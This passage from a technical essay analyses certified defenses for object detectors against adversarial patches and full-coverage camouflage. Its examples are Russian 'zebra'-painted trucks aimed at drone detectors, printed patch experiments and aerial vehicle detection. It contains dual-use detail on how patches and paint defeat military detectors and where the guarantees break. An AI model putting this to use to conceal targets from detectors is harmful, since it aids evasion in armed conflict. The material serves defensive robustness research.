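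The certificate for the painted vehicle must cover 300 pixels. These are only 0.6% of a 224 × 224 image, but the classifier could keep at most 115 of the 50,176 pixels in each vote. On average, about 14 of those 115 would lie on the vehicle. To certify all 300 pixels, the classifier would have to recognize a truck from these few isolated pixels in nearly every vote.

Cropping the image to the vehicle does not help, because the marks then make up 5% of the picture and the classifier can keep at most 13 pixels. A higher-resolution camera does not help either, because the number of changed pixels grows in proportion to the total. If a camouflage net altered 30% of the vehicle's visible surface, the classifier could keep at most one pixel.

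This threat model is much harder to certify against than a patch because the changed pixels can be scattered. A 32 × 32 patch contains 1,024 pixels, more than three times as many as the six marks, yet PatchCleanser certifies about 62% of ImageNet images against it because one mask can cover the whole patch. When the attacker can place 300 pixels freely, almost any large part of the vehicle can contain some of them. A detector may still find a vehicle with mud or paint on it, but once the marks are spread over the whole vehicle, neither a bounding patch nor a pixel limit is likely to provide a useful certificate.

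## Can a guarantee hold when the pattern covers the whole vehicle?

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with black-and-white stripes began to circulate online. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reproduces a post of 29 May that shows a KamAZ truck in a "zebra" pattern. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one with roughly straight stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both designs cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tires.

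Russian military bloggers say the paint should confuse the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks. According to RFE/RL, these strikes reach up to 200 kilometers behind the front. The operator reportedly selects an object, which the drone's software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it by itself.

### Why the stripes might work

Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to connect colors, patterns and textures with labels. Dark green paint and the letter "Z" are obvious cues for Russian trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the stripes push the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images used in training. The detector may then miss the truck, as in a hiding attack. None of these reports suggests that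 anyone calculated the stripes to defeat a particular detector, as researchers do with adversarial patches.

Major Mykola Kolesnyk of Ukraine's 422nd Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment said on 3 June that the paint would not stop his forces from burning the trucks, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures. He could be right even if the paint does weaken the detector, because people still take part in the attacks. Newdick points out that the stripes make a truck much easier for people to see, and a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense innovation program, told RFE/RL that a person authorizes every strike.

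Other skeptics cite the history of "dazzle" paint, which the Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and speed. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express objects that such patterns made sense only for large ships at long distances, according to УНІАН's *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж*. This is a good argument against using dazzle paint to spoil a gunner's aim, but a detector trained on green trucks might still fail to recognize a striped one.

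Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the effect. By September 2026, similar patterns had appeared on small anti-submarine ships of Russia's Baltic Fleet, some of which also had house fronts painted on them. Volný's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny“* (2026) still described the method as unverified in combat. A basic test would be to film the same trucks with and without stripes, from the same heights and angles, and compare the detector's recall. Wrecked striped trucks can't replace this test because they don't show how many other striped trucks a drone missed or whether a person chose the target.

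### If the attacker may set every pixel

To certify a detector against full-coverage camouflage with the methods described so far, the defender would have to treat the whole vehicle as the patch. The earlier argument about a real tank and a picture of one, applied in reverse, rules out such a certificate.

Suppose two photographs show the same open ground, one with a truck and one without. An attacker who may set every pixel where the photographs differ, including the truck and its shadow, can turn the first into the second. A detector certified to detect the truck against this attacker would therefore have to report a truck on the empty ground too.

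The detector would have to report many such trucks. A 620 × 620 pixel image has room for 18 non-overlapping trucks of 200 × 100 pixels. If 18 photographs of the same ground each showed a truck in a different one of these places, and all 18 trucks had certificates, the detector would have to report all 18 in a photograph of the empty ground. Under ObjectSeeker's loosest condition, T = 0, one "truck" box around the whole image would be enough. If each box must have an IoU above 0.5 with its truck, no box can count for two trucks, so the detector would have to draw 18 false boxes.

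The vote count in column smoothing also rules out a certificate for a fully painted truck. If a truck is 100 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, paint on it can affect 100 + 19 − 1 = 118 columns of width 19. A certificate would require a lead of more than 2 × 118 = 236 votes, but there are only 224 columns.

The impossibility argument applies only if the attacker controls the entire area where the photographs differ. If the cab stays unpainted, or the shadow lies outside the allowed region, the attacked image still differs from the empty scene. A certificate is then possible in principle, but the detector has to recognize the truck from the parts the attacker can't change.

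### What happens as the patch grows

Xiang and colleagues used the YOLOR detector and VOC images to test how ObjectSeeker's certified recall changes with patch size. Certified recall against over-patches gradually fell as a single square patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, but it barely changed against close-patches and far-patches.

When over-patches, which sit on top of the object, were enlarged to as much as 100% of the image, the certified recall curves for different numbers of dividing lines were very similar. Adding lines therefore does little to protect an object against a large over-patch. Certified recall must reach zero at 100%, because part of a patch that fills the image appears in every half-image.

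The earlier example of a truck 200 pixels long and 100 high in a 620 × 620 image shows why recall falls. Here ObjectSeeker's lines are 20 pixels apart, and the table gives the longest part of the truck it can leave visible after removing a square patch from the middle.

| Width of the patch | Share of the image | Visible length of the truck | Share of the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 pixels | 1.0% | 60 pixels | 30% |
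| 120 pixels | 3.7% | 40 pixels | 20% |
| 160 pixels | 6.7% | 20 pixels | 10% |
| 200 pixels | 10.4% | none | 0% |

A square patch has to cover 10.4% of the image to hide this truck, because it must be as wide as the truck is long. Paint follows the truck's shape, so it needs to cover only the 5.2% of the image that the truck occupies. The danger to a particular vehicle therefore depends on how much of the vehicle lies outside the patch, much more than on the patch's share of the image.

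The stable results for close-patches and far-patches are useful for a convoy. Suppose soldiers paint one truck and leave the next one green. The painted truck then counts as a patch elsewhere in the image. If the green truck has a certificate against a patch of that size and position, no pattern on the painted truck can make ObjectSeeker miss the green one. This protection ends if the soldiers paint the green truck too.

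### What paint cannot change

Real paint gives an attacker much less freedom than the patch threat model does. In the model, the attacker can choose new pixels for every photograph, with full knowledge of the background. A painter has to choose one pattern before knowing where the vehicle will be, how it will be lit or from which direction a drone will approach. To hide the vehicle, the pattern would have to match the surrounding ground from the drone's viewpoint, even as the vehicle drives from grass onto asphalt.

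Paint also leaves the truck's physical shape unchanged. Several cues remain:

- Outline. The truck still ends where it ended before, and the gaps around its wheels are still there. A stripe that matches the ground can hide part of an edge, but the next stripe will usually make the edge stand out.
- Shadow. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a truck 3 meters high casts a shadow 3 meters long on level ground. If each pixel covers 10 centimeters, the shadow is 30 pixels long.
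- Height. If a drone 100 meters up flies 20 meters sideways, the roof of the truck shifts by about 60 centimeters relative to the ground in its images. A flat picture of a truck on the road would not shift.
- Motion. A moving truck changes its position between video frames, whatever its color.

An ordinary detector may not use these cues. It processes one image at a time, so it cannot measure height from two viewpoints or detect motion, and it may have learned to rely on green paint more than on shadows. The stripes can therefore succeed even though the image contains enough evidence of a truck.

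The impossibility argument shows only that no detector can withstand an attacker who controls every pixel of the truck and its shadow, and no painter has that much control. A detector might find every striped truck in practice and still have no certificate for any of them under the patch model. When camouflage covers the whole vehicle, the model therefore neither guarantees detection nor shows that the paint works.

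A useful proof would need a threat model that contains only the images that painting the vehicle can produce. The defender would start from the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, allow any color at each point on its surface, and calculate how it would look from a given viewpoint in a given light. The verifier would then have to show that the detector finds the vehicle whatever its colors are. None of the certificates described so far uses such a model. Even this model would include hard cases, such as a truck painted exactly the color of the road and seen from directly above at noon, with almost no shadow.

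### Limiting the total size of the change

Another kind of certificate lets the attacker change the whole image but limits the total amount of change. This seems to suit camouflage better, because it doesn't require any part of the vehicle to remain untouched. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed the first certificate of this kind for object detectors. The usual measure is the length of the change,

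‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²),

where each δ is the change in one color value of one pixel. In the calculations below, color values run from 0 to 1.

Their method, median smoothing, makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, cleans the copies with a denoising network and runs an ordinary detector on all of them. It then takes the median of each box coordinate over the 2,000 runs. Detectors can return boxes in a different order each time, so the method groups the boxes by label and location and sorts them before taking the medians. Otherwise it might combine the left edges of different trucks.

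The median works better than the mean because a few extreme results hardly affect it. If a handful of noisy copies produce a box at the wrong end of the image, the mean position shifts, but the median stays almost where it was. The certificate rests on a limit to how far an attack can move the median. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attack is shorter than ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the results for the original image,

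Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the percentiles are 7.5% and 92.5%. Suppose the left edge of a truck's box is at column 96 at the lower percentile and at column 104 at the upper one. No attack shorter than 0.36 can then move the median edge outside columns 96 to 104. The system actually uses slightly wider limits, because 2,000 runs give only an estimate of the percentiles. Each limit holds with 99.999% confidence.

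Each of the four edges has a lower and an upper limit, which gives 16 extreme boxes. The verifier calculates each box's IoU with the true box and certifies the object if the lowest IoU is above 0.5 and the label cannot change. This guarantee is stricter about position than ObjectSeeker's usual one, which allows boxes of any size.

The results were weak even for very small changes. On COCO, the undefended YOLOv3 detector had an average precision of 48.66%. Median smoothing lowered this to 32.04% on clean images, and the certified average precision was only 4.18%. When Chiang and colleagues ran an attack within the limit, recall fell by only 1.1%, so they concluded that the certificate probably understates the detector's real robustness by a wide margin. The method is also slow, taking 33 seconds per image on a computer that runs the detector 60 times per second.

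### How large a change the paint makes

Consider a truck that measures 100 × 60 pixels in the image. It has 6,000 pixels with three color values each, or 18,000 values in total. If the paint changes every value by 0.5, the length of the change is

√(18,000 × 0.5²) = √4,500 ≈ 67.

This is about 186 times the certified limit of 0.36. White stripes over half of the truck would give a length of about 47. Even changing a single pixel by 0.5 in all three colors gives a length of 0.87, which exceeds the limit. To stay within the limit, a change spread evenly over the whole truck must shift each color value by less than 0.003, which is less than one level in an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels.

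Even when the truck is far enough away to cover only 10 × 6 pixels, the same paint makes a change of length 6.7, which is still almost 19 times too large.

The defender could try to raise the limit by adding more noise. But covering a length of 67 with the same percentiles would require a σ of about 47, and the whole range from black to white is only 1. No detector could find anything in such an image. More agreement between the runs would not help much either. Even if all 2,000 noisy copies gave the same box, the number of runs would limit the certificate to a length of about 0.63 at the stated confidence.

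A better method could not overcome the gap, because the impossibility argument returns once the limit is large enough to cover the paint. Suppose the green truck differs from the ground by 0.3 in each color value, and its shadow covers another 3,000 pixels with a similar difference. The photograph with the truck and the photograph without it are then separated by a length of

√(27,000 × 0.3²) ≈ 49.

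This is less than 67, the length of the paint job, so a certificate that covered every change up to that length would also cover removing the truck and its shadow completely. In this example, the green truck is more similar to the empty ground than to its own striped version, so a measure that only adds up pixel differences cannot distinguish a repainted truck from a missing one.

Chiang and colleagues propose combining their method with Levine and Feizi's column voting to protect detectors against patches. This might improve certificates for small patches, but a patch covering the whole truck could still make it look like empty ground.

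### Retraining the detector

Without a certificate, the defender can still train the detector to recognize painted vehicles. The earliest physical attacks on detectors already covered whole objects. Chiang and colleagues cite two from 2018 that altered the entire surface of a stop sign, and later ones that used printed patches or patterned clothing to hide people. A stop sign is easier to disguise than a truck because it is flat and drivers see it mostly from the front, while a pattern on a truck has to work from the sides and from above.

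There is less military evidence. In 2023, Russia began placing old tires on the wings of parked bombers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane from above when it has tires on its wings. She gave this as a general example while discussing AI models and their data, so her remark doesn't show how often the tires have protected a bomber.

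The simplest response is to train the detector on pictures of the new pattern. Humphreys told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern, forcing developers to start again. Newdick is more optimistic about the training, since developers can do it quickly in a simulated environment. He adds that a drone could be trained to detect the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, and the paint would then help the attacker find the truck. But he also cites Moore's warning that programmers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain little once a new one appears.

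Training on a pattern can also create false targets. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprinted France 24 report, researcher Branka Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

Training the detector to ignore paint would avoid the race between patterns, but the detector would then have to rely on shape, and a civilian truck can have the same shape as a military one. De Cubber told RFE/RL that a system trained on military buses should not extend what it has learned to school buses. Color and markings help distinguish the two. The trucks in question share roads with civilians, so a detector that ignores paint needs a person or another sensor to decide which trucks are military.

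In adversarial training, the developer calculates attacks against the detector during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway, so the method doesn't need photographs of new camouflage. Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang did this in 2019 with attacks on both the labels and the positions of the boxes. Chiang and colleagues describe their system as effective in tests but, like other uncertified defenses, open to stronger attacks.

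A developer can at least test whether the training carries over to new patterns. They could train the detector on trucks with straight stripes, then test it on trucks with unseen swirling patterns, on roads that also carry civilian trucks. If recall is much lower on the swirls, the detector has learned to recognize the stripes rather than the truck. Similar recall on both would be encouraging, but another pattern could still be harder to detect.

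## Does a guarantee about pixels hold for a printed pattern and a real camera?

A patch certificate applies to the pixels that a model receives, but a physical attacker prints a pattern, which a camera then turns into pixels. The certificate's worst case covers the pixel values that the printed pattern can produce inside the patch, but it may not cover all the pixels that the pattern changes. The common view that the certificate is conservative in this setting, because a printed pattern is weaker than the worst patch in the proof, is therefore only partly right. The same applies to *PatchCensor*'s claim that a guarantee against the worst attack of a fixed patch size also covers natural disturbances.

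### What printing takes away from the attacker

In the threat model, the attacker may give every pixel in the patch any value. A printer can't reproduce every color, and according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), printers and cameras handle fine detail poorly. *AdvScene* (2026) adds that a printed patch must work despite sensor noise and changes in viewpoint, distance and light. These limits only reduce the attacker's options, so a proof that covers all pixel values also covers everything a printer can produce.

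In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how well such attacks work once printed. They designed patches against a YOLOv3 car detector, printed them on coated paper and filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building (40 meters up) and from a drone at 60 meters. One design was a 1.19 × 0.84 meter patch on the car's roof, and another was three strips on the ground around the car. The table shows how much of the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object, remained with the patch in place.

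| Scene and patch | Score remaining, digital patch | Score remaining, printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 20–34% |
| Side street, strips around the car | 19% | 43% and 75% |
| Car park, roof | 12% | 21%, 51% and 75% |

The comparison is rough because the digital figures are averages over many cars and the printed ones come from two or three. On the side street, printing hardly weakened the roof patch, but it made the strips much less effective. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch, 75% of that is 0.68, which is still above Du and colleagues' detection threshold of 0.5.

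Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of Du and colleagues' experiment with the same patch designs and the same type of detector. On side-street images, average precision fell from 56.2% to 6.0% with the roof patch and to 7.5% with the strips. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20.0%. For printed patches, Woo and Lee list the same 11 values as Du and colleagues, whom they credit, so their table is not a second physical test.

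Woo and Lee conclude that the strips work best digitally and the roof patch works best in print, but this reversal depends on the measure. The strips reduced objectness scores more (by 85.5%, compared with 72.6%), but the roof patch reduced average precision more, even in the digital test. They also conclude that simulating weather while designing a patch doesn't make it more effective. Objectness scores support this, but when measured by average precision, the patches designed with simulated weather were more effective in all six comparisons.

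Printing can also cause problems for the defender. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches under five light levels, from 3, 6 and 9 meters. The attacks became weaker in brighter light, but PAD, which had done well in digital tests, did worse than many other defenses because it often misidentified people as patches.

### How a patch changes pixels outside its outline

The proofs behind PatchCleanser and ObjectSeeker no longer apply if the patch changes even one pixel outside the mask by a single brightness level, although the model's output would very probably stay the same.

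Digital tests avoid this problem because the researcher pastes the patch directly into the image. Saxena and colleagues, for example, used only digital patches and left physical stickers to future work. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) criticizes earlier work on physical attacks for assuming that the lens, sensor and image processing leave the pattern intact.

A larger mask can absorb changes that stay within a few pixels of the patch. No published test of a certified defense seems to have measured this local spread, but the usual processing steps give an idea of its size:

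- Lens blur mixes neighboring pixels. *DeepCert* (2021) models it as a weighted sum over a square 2k + 1 pixels wide, which spreads a change k pixels in each direction. Movement adds to the blur. A drone flying at 15 meters per second moves 3 centimeters during an exposure of 1/500 second, or three pixels if each pixel covers 1 centimeter.
- Color reconstruction fills in missing values. Most color sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera calculates the other two from nearby pixels. If it uses a 5 × 5 neighborhood, a change can spread two pixels in each direction.
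- JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds the values that describe each block. Changing one pixel can therefore alter the whole block. Many cameras store color at half resolution, so a color block covers 16 × 16 pixels.
- Resizing blends the edge of the patch with its surroundings.

### A 96-pixel patch in a smaller image

Suppose a camera produces an image 672 pixels wide and software shrinks it to a width of 224 pixels for the model. A patch 96 pixels wide shrinks to 32 pixels, so a certificate for 32-pixel patches seems to cover it.

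With bicubic resizing, a common method, each new pixel can depend on original pixels up to five positions from its center. The patch can therefore affect two extra columns on each side, making its footprint 36 pixels wide. Changing the whole patch from black to white shifts the outermost column by only about three of 256 brightness levels, but the certificate allows no change there.

If the resized patch occupies columns 32–63, its footprint spans columns 30–65. PatchCleanser's first mask ends at column 63 and its second starts at column 33, so no mask covers the whole footprint.

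The defender can restore the guarantee by certifying a larger patch. The table shows what this requires for PatchCleanser with six masks per axis and for column smoothing with 19-pixel columns. The last row assumes the camera saves a JPEG before resizing, so the original patch can affect seven color blocks, or 112 pixels.

| Effects included | Width to certify | Width of PatchCleanser's masks | Lead required in column smoothing |
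|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | more than 100 votes |
| Resizing | 36 pixels | 67 pixels | more than 108 votes |
| JPEG and resizing | 41 pixels | 71 pixels | more than 118 votes |

A defense can therefore allow for local spread with little loss. With the ViT, PatchCleanser certified only about three percentage points fewer ImageNet images against a patch about 39 pixels wide than against a 32-pixel one. Some images lose their certificate, such as the earlier truck with a lead of 105 votes. ObjectSeeker can allow for the spread without new masks.

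### Changes that no mask removes

Automatic exposure can spread the effect of a patch over the whole image. Suppose a camera keeps average brightness at 40% of full white, and an attacker's patch turns 2% of the picture from average gray to white. Average brightness rises to 41.2%, and the camera lowers the exposure by about 3%. If pixel values are proportional to light, a pixel at level 128 anywhere else in the picture drops to 124. Automatic white balance can shift colors in the same way, and gain control in thermal cameras raises a similar problem.

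Video compression can also spread a patch's effect across the image, with no fixed limit on how far. Encoders predict blocks from neighboring blocks and earlier frames, and many lower the quality elsewhere when one area contains a lot of detail. Running the detector on the drone, before compression, avoids this.

Glare from ordinary paper is negligible. *ISETHDR* (2024) reports that any pair of lens surfaces typically reflects less than one ten-thousandth of the incoming light, which for white paper is about 0.03 brightness levels. But if sunlight glinting off a shiny surface is 1,000 times brighter than white paper, the same reflection can add about 25 levels. *DoubleStar* (2021) found that the reflected spot appears opposite the light source, mirrored through the center of the image, so a mask over the shiny surface usually misses it. Strong light can also cause veiling glare, which *Toward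 Flare-Free Images* (2023) describes as a haze that lowers contrast around the source. Coatings and lens hoods reduce stray light but cannot eliminate it, according to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025).

A certificate that covers only changes up to a certain total size (L2 norm), like the one Chiang and colleagues get from median smoothing, does not solve this problem. If every color value in a 224 × 224 image changes by one level out of 255, the total change is about 1.5, more than four times their certified limit of 0.36.

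Exposure is easier to handle because it scales the whole image by a single factor. The attacked photograph is a patched version of a slightly darker or brighter clean image, so the guarantee holds again if the verifier certifies every such version. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) used this kind of exhaustive check for image changes with a limited number of possible settings. In the example above, the factor ranges from about 0.97 to 1.02, and rounding to 256 levels leaves at most about 1,600 different images. Running PatchCleanser's 666 predictions on all of them would take about five hours at 16.7 milliseconds per prediction, which is feasible for a small test set. White balance can scale three colors separately, which could produce billions of versions, so the defender should fix it in advance. Fixing the exposure as well would avoid the extra check but leave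 some pictures too dark or too bright.

### Viewing angle, shadows and reflections

A square patch seen from an angle is no longer square in the image, but this does not invalidate the certificate as long as an allowed rectangle contains the whole visible patch. The same is true of a patch on a curved surface. For a flat patch, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula that converts a change in camera position into new image coordinates. This conversion keeps straight lines straight, so the patch's four corners are enough to find a rectangle that contains it, provided the software has corrected any lens distortion.

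The rectangle that contains a patch can be much larger than the patch. If a drone's camera turns by 45 degrees, a 32-pixel square needs a rectangle about 46 pixels wide. Any rectangle that contains all three strips in the tests by Du and colleagues also contains most of the car, so the defender has to treat them as three patches.

An upright board casts a shadow that the attacker partly controls, so the certified region must include the shadow. A flat sticker casts almost none. A reflection of the patch in a puddle or a car window counts as a second patch unless the same rectangle covers both.

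### Proofs that include the camera

Some researchers have included the camera in formal proofs, though not for patches. *veriFIRE* (2026) verifies a wildfire detector together with its sensor's blur. The manufacturer's blur formula was too difficult for the verifier, so the team trained a second network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The proof therefore applies to the imitation, but the team considers the imitation's error negligible compared with sensor noise.

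*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) calculates limits on the image a camera can produce of a known target when the camera's position and, optionally, its parameters are uncertain. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) calculates upper and lower limits for the image as a camera moves through a 3D scene. *TSS* (2020) certifies classifiers against combinations of blur, small shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast, and *GSmooth* (2022) extends this to more complex image transformations.

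These methods could in principle be applied to a patch. The verifier would let the printed pattern's colors vary, calculate how the camera would record them, and follow the possible pixel values through the network. But this resembles the interval method of Chiang and colleagues, which they judged unlikely to scale to ImageNet. For now, it is more practical to keep the existing masking proofs and measure the actual size of the patch's footprint.

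### Measuring the footprint

A tester can examine the software and the lens separately. For the software, the tester takes an unprocessed sensor file, makes a copy in which only the values inside the patch are changed, and runs the normal processing on both. Both versions come from the same recording, so noise causes no differences, and every pixel that differs in the model's input belongs to the footprint. The tester should repeat this with many patterns and positions, because the result depends on how the patch lines up with the JPEG blocks. These trials could still miss the worst case, so the tester should also calculate the maximum spread from the filter and block sizes.

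To test the lens, the tester fixes the camera, exposure and lighting, then photographs a black board and a white board in the same place. Noise makes single photographs differ everywhere, so the tester averages many photographs of each board. If the noise is about two brightness levels, averaging 400 lowers it to about 0.1. Pixels that still differ by clearly more than this belong to the footprint. The test should include the corners of the picture, where blur is often worse, and a lens as dirty as it gets in use, since *Flare7K* (2022) shows that dirt enlarges the area of glare. Any protective filter should stay on the lens, because *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) says such filters make flare more likely.

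Suppose the board is 96 pixels wide at the closest distance the defender wants to cover, and lens blur adds three pixels on each side. The footprint is then 102 pixels wide before resizing and up to 38 pixels afterwards, not counting the effects of color reconstruction or JPEG compression. The defender should certify at least this size, plus a margin for measurement error.

Lens blur has no sharp edge, so the measurement can only show that any remaining change is too small to detect. The guarantee depends on this measurement as well as the mathematical proof, and the tester has to repeat the measurement after any change to the lens or the image-processing software.

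## What is left of the guarantee for small targets seen from far above?

Researchers usually state a patch's size as a share of the whole image, but as the example of the painted truck showed, the share of the vehicle it covers matters much more. In aerial images the two shares are very different. In a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image at 10 centimeters per pixel, a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide measures 45 × 18 pixels, or 0.08% of the image. A square patch covering 1% of the image, the size in ObjectSeeker's main tests, is 102 pixels wide, or about 10 meters on the ground. It can hide the car completely, so no detector could certify the car against it.

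A patch that fits on the car is far smaller. The 1.19 × 0.84 meter roof patch in the study by Woo and Lee measures about 12 × 8 pixels at this scale. It covers 12% of the car but only 0.009% of the image. If the drone doubles its height, the patch covers a quarter as much of the image but still 12% of the car.

For aerial images, the defender should therefore state the patch's size in meters or as a share of the vehicle. ObjectSeeker's verifier allows this because it checks each object separately against any set of patch regions the defender specifies.

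Nobody appears to have published a certified result against patches for aerial or satellite images. Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on everyday photographs and street scenes. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of aerial car detection, describes certified defenses as rare in object detection. Without measurements, we can at least use geometry to work out which certificates are possible.

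### When the masks are coarser than the car

ObjectSeeker's usual 30 lines in each direction are 34 pixels apart in this image. If the car lies parallel to the image's lower edge, at most one horizontal line crosses it. The number of vertical lines that cross it depends on its position.

In 24 of the 34 alignments, only one vertical line crosses the car. An attacker can then place the 12 × 8 pixel roof patch so that it straddles every line on the car. Any mask that removes the patch also removes the whole car, so a certificate is impossible. In the other ten alignments, two vertical lines cross the car. The attacker can block one of them, and the other leaves at most five of the car's 45 columns visible.

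Lines 5 pixels apart would leave at least 13 columns of the car visible wherever the patch lies. This spacing requires 204 lines in each direction and 816 masked images. A computer that runs the detector 60 times per second would need almost 14 seconds to process them, and a truck traveling at 54 km/h covers about 200 meters in that time. Even a line at every pixel would leave no more than 17 columns visible at one end of the car when the patch is in the middle, so the detector would still have to recognize a car from a piece less than 2 meters long.

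DetectorGuard does no better with the settings its inventors tested. In its 416-pixel-wide images, the car shrinks to 18 × 7 pixels and covers at most eight cells of the feature grid. But certification requires a cluster of 24 marked cells inside the car's true box, so no car of this size can be certified, however small the patch.

### Cutting the image into tiles

Tiling is common with large aerial images. In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, for example, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) cut satellite images into pieces of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels before running their detector. A defender could cut the example image further, into 25 tiles of 256 × 256 pixels. If neighboring tiles overlap by 64 pixels, every car lies completely inside at least one tile.

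With 30 lines in each direction, the lines in a tile are 9 pixels apart. The 25 tiles need 25 × 121 = 3,025 detector runs, but each tile has a sixteenth of a full image's pixels. The table assumes that run time is proportional to the number of pixels and that the computer processes 60 full images per second. The last row is for a camera that zooms in by a factor of four and takes 25 overlapping pictures.

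| Method | Distance between lines | Part of the car's length that stays visible | Cost in full-image runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 30 lines | 34 pixels | often none | 121 | 2 s |
| Whole image, 204 lines | 5 pixels | at least 13 of 45 pixels | 817 | 14 s |
| 25 tiles, 30 lines each | 9 pixels | at least 9 of 45 pixels | 189 | 3 s |
| 25 tiles, 51 lines each | 5 pixels | at least 13 of 45 pixels | 320 | 5 s |
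| Fourfold zoom, 25 pictures, 30 lines each | 34 pixels | at least 39 of 180 pixels | 3,025 | 50 s |

For the same distance between lines, tiling takes less than half the computation of masking the whole image. But the patch stays just as large relative to the car, and the detector loses some of the surroundings that may help it recognize a vehicle.

The proof carries over to tiles with one change. For each patch position, the verifier looks for a tile that contains the car and a mask that removes every attacked pixel in that tile. Combining the tiles' results with ordinary duplicate removal is unsafe, because it keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it. An attacker could create a false box with high confidence and cause the correct one to be deleted. ObjectSeeker's pruning rule avoids this if the system applies it to the boxes from all tiles together.

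Tiling also gives a guarantee against distant patches, even without masks. If a tile contains the car but no part of the patch, the detector returns the same boxes for that tile as it would without an attack. A system that keeps these boxes will always report any car it would have found in that tile on the clean image. The guarantee covers a pattern on a roof or vehicle more than 26 meters from the car, but not a patch on the car itself. Running the detector on all 25 tiles takes only as much compute as 1.6 runs on the full image.

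Enlarging the tiles in software adds no information, though it may help a detector trained mostly on larger vehicles. The system should apply the masks before enlarging the tiles, so that resizing cannot spread the patch beyond the masks.

### Zooming in

Using a longer lens or flying lower adds real detail. With fourfold zoom, the car measures 180 × 72 pixels and the roof patch 48 × 34. The patch still covers 12% of the car, but the visible piece of the car is at least 39 × 72 pixels, compared with 9 × 18 in the tiled image with 30 lines, so the detector has a much better chance of recognizing it.

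Searching this way is slow because each picture covers only a sixteenth of the ground. The drone could save time by first searching a wide view and zooming in only where the detector reports something. This would break the guarantee, because an attacker who hides the car in the wide view also prevents the closer look. To keep the guarantee, the camera would have to scan the whole area on a fixed schedule, or the wide search would need its own certificate.

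### How small a patch can hide an aircraft

Adhikari and colleagues tested how the size, position, number and color of patches affect their ability to hide aircraft. They attacked the YOLOv2 detector on 850 satellite images, used in place of drone footage. For comparison, they put patches of random noise in the same places, because covering part of an aircraft with any pattern makes it harder to detect. They counted the detector's results on the original images as correct, so average precision without a patch is 100% by definition.

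| Patch | Share of the aircraft's box | Average precision, random noise | Average precision, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Small and less colorful, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.3% | 77.4% |
| Two smaller ones, on the aircraft | 1.1% together | 95.4% | 48.9% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | same size as the large patch above | 99.0% | 83.3% |

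The small patch is the most worrying for a defender. On an aircraft with a box 100 pixels wide, it measures 10 × 10 pixels and covers 0.01% of the image. Splitting roughly the same area into two patches weakened the attack slightly but would make certification much harder. Adhikari and colleagues pasted all these patches into the images digitally and did not test a printed one.

### Vehicles seen from drones

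Drone pictures vary more than satellite images in angle, distance and light. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas used VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs. A patch covering 30% of each object's box lowered the mean average precision of a small YOLOv5 detector from 0.66 to 0.11, while random noise lowered it to 0.40. The patch hid 78% of previously detected cars when it covered 30% of the box, and 41% when it covered 20%.

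The attacker didn't need to know the exact model. Patches made for the small detector hid 69% of cars from one version of a larger YOLOv5 and 79% from another. The larger detectors are closely related in design to the small one, however, and Shrestha and colleagues left tests of printed patches and other families of detectors to future work.

In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) attacked seven detectors on the same collection with patches covering 20% of the box. On average, the attack hid 84% of the vehicles the detectors had found before. A plain gray patch of the same size hid 53%.

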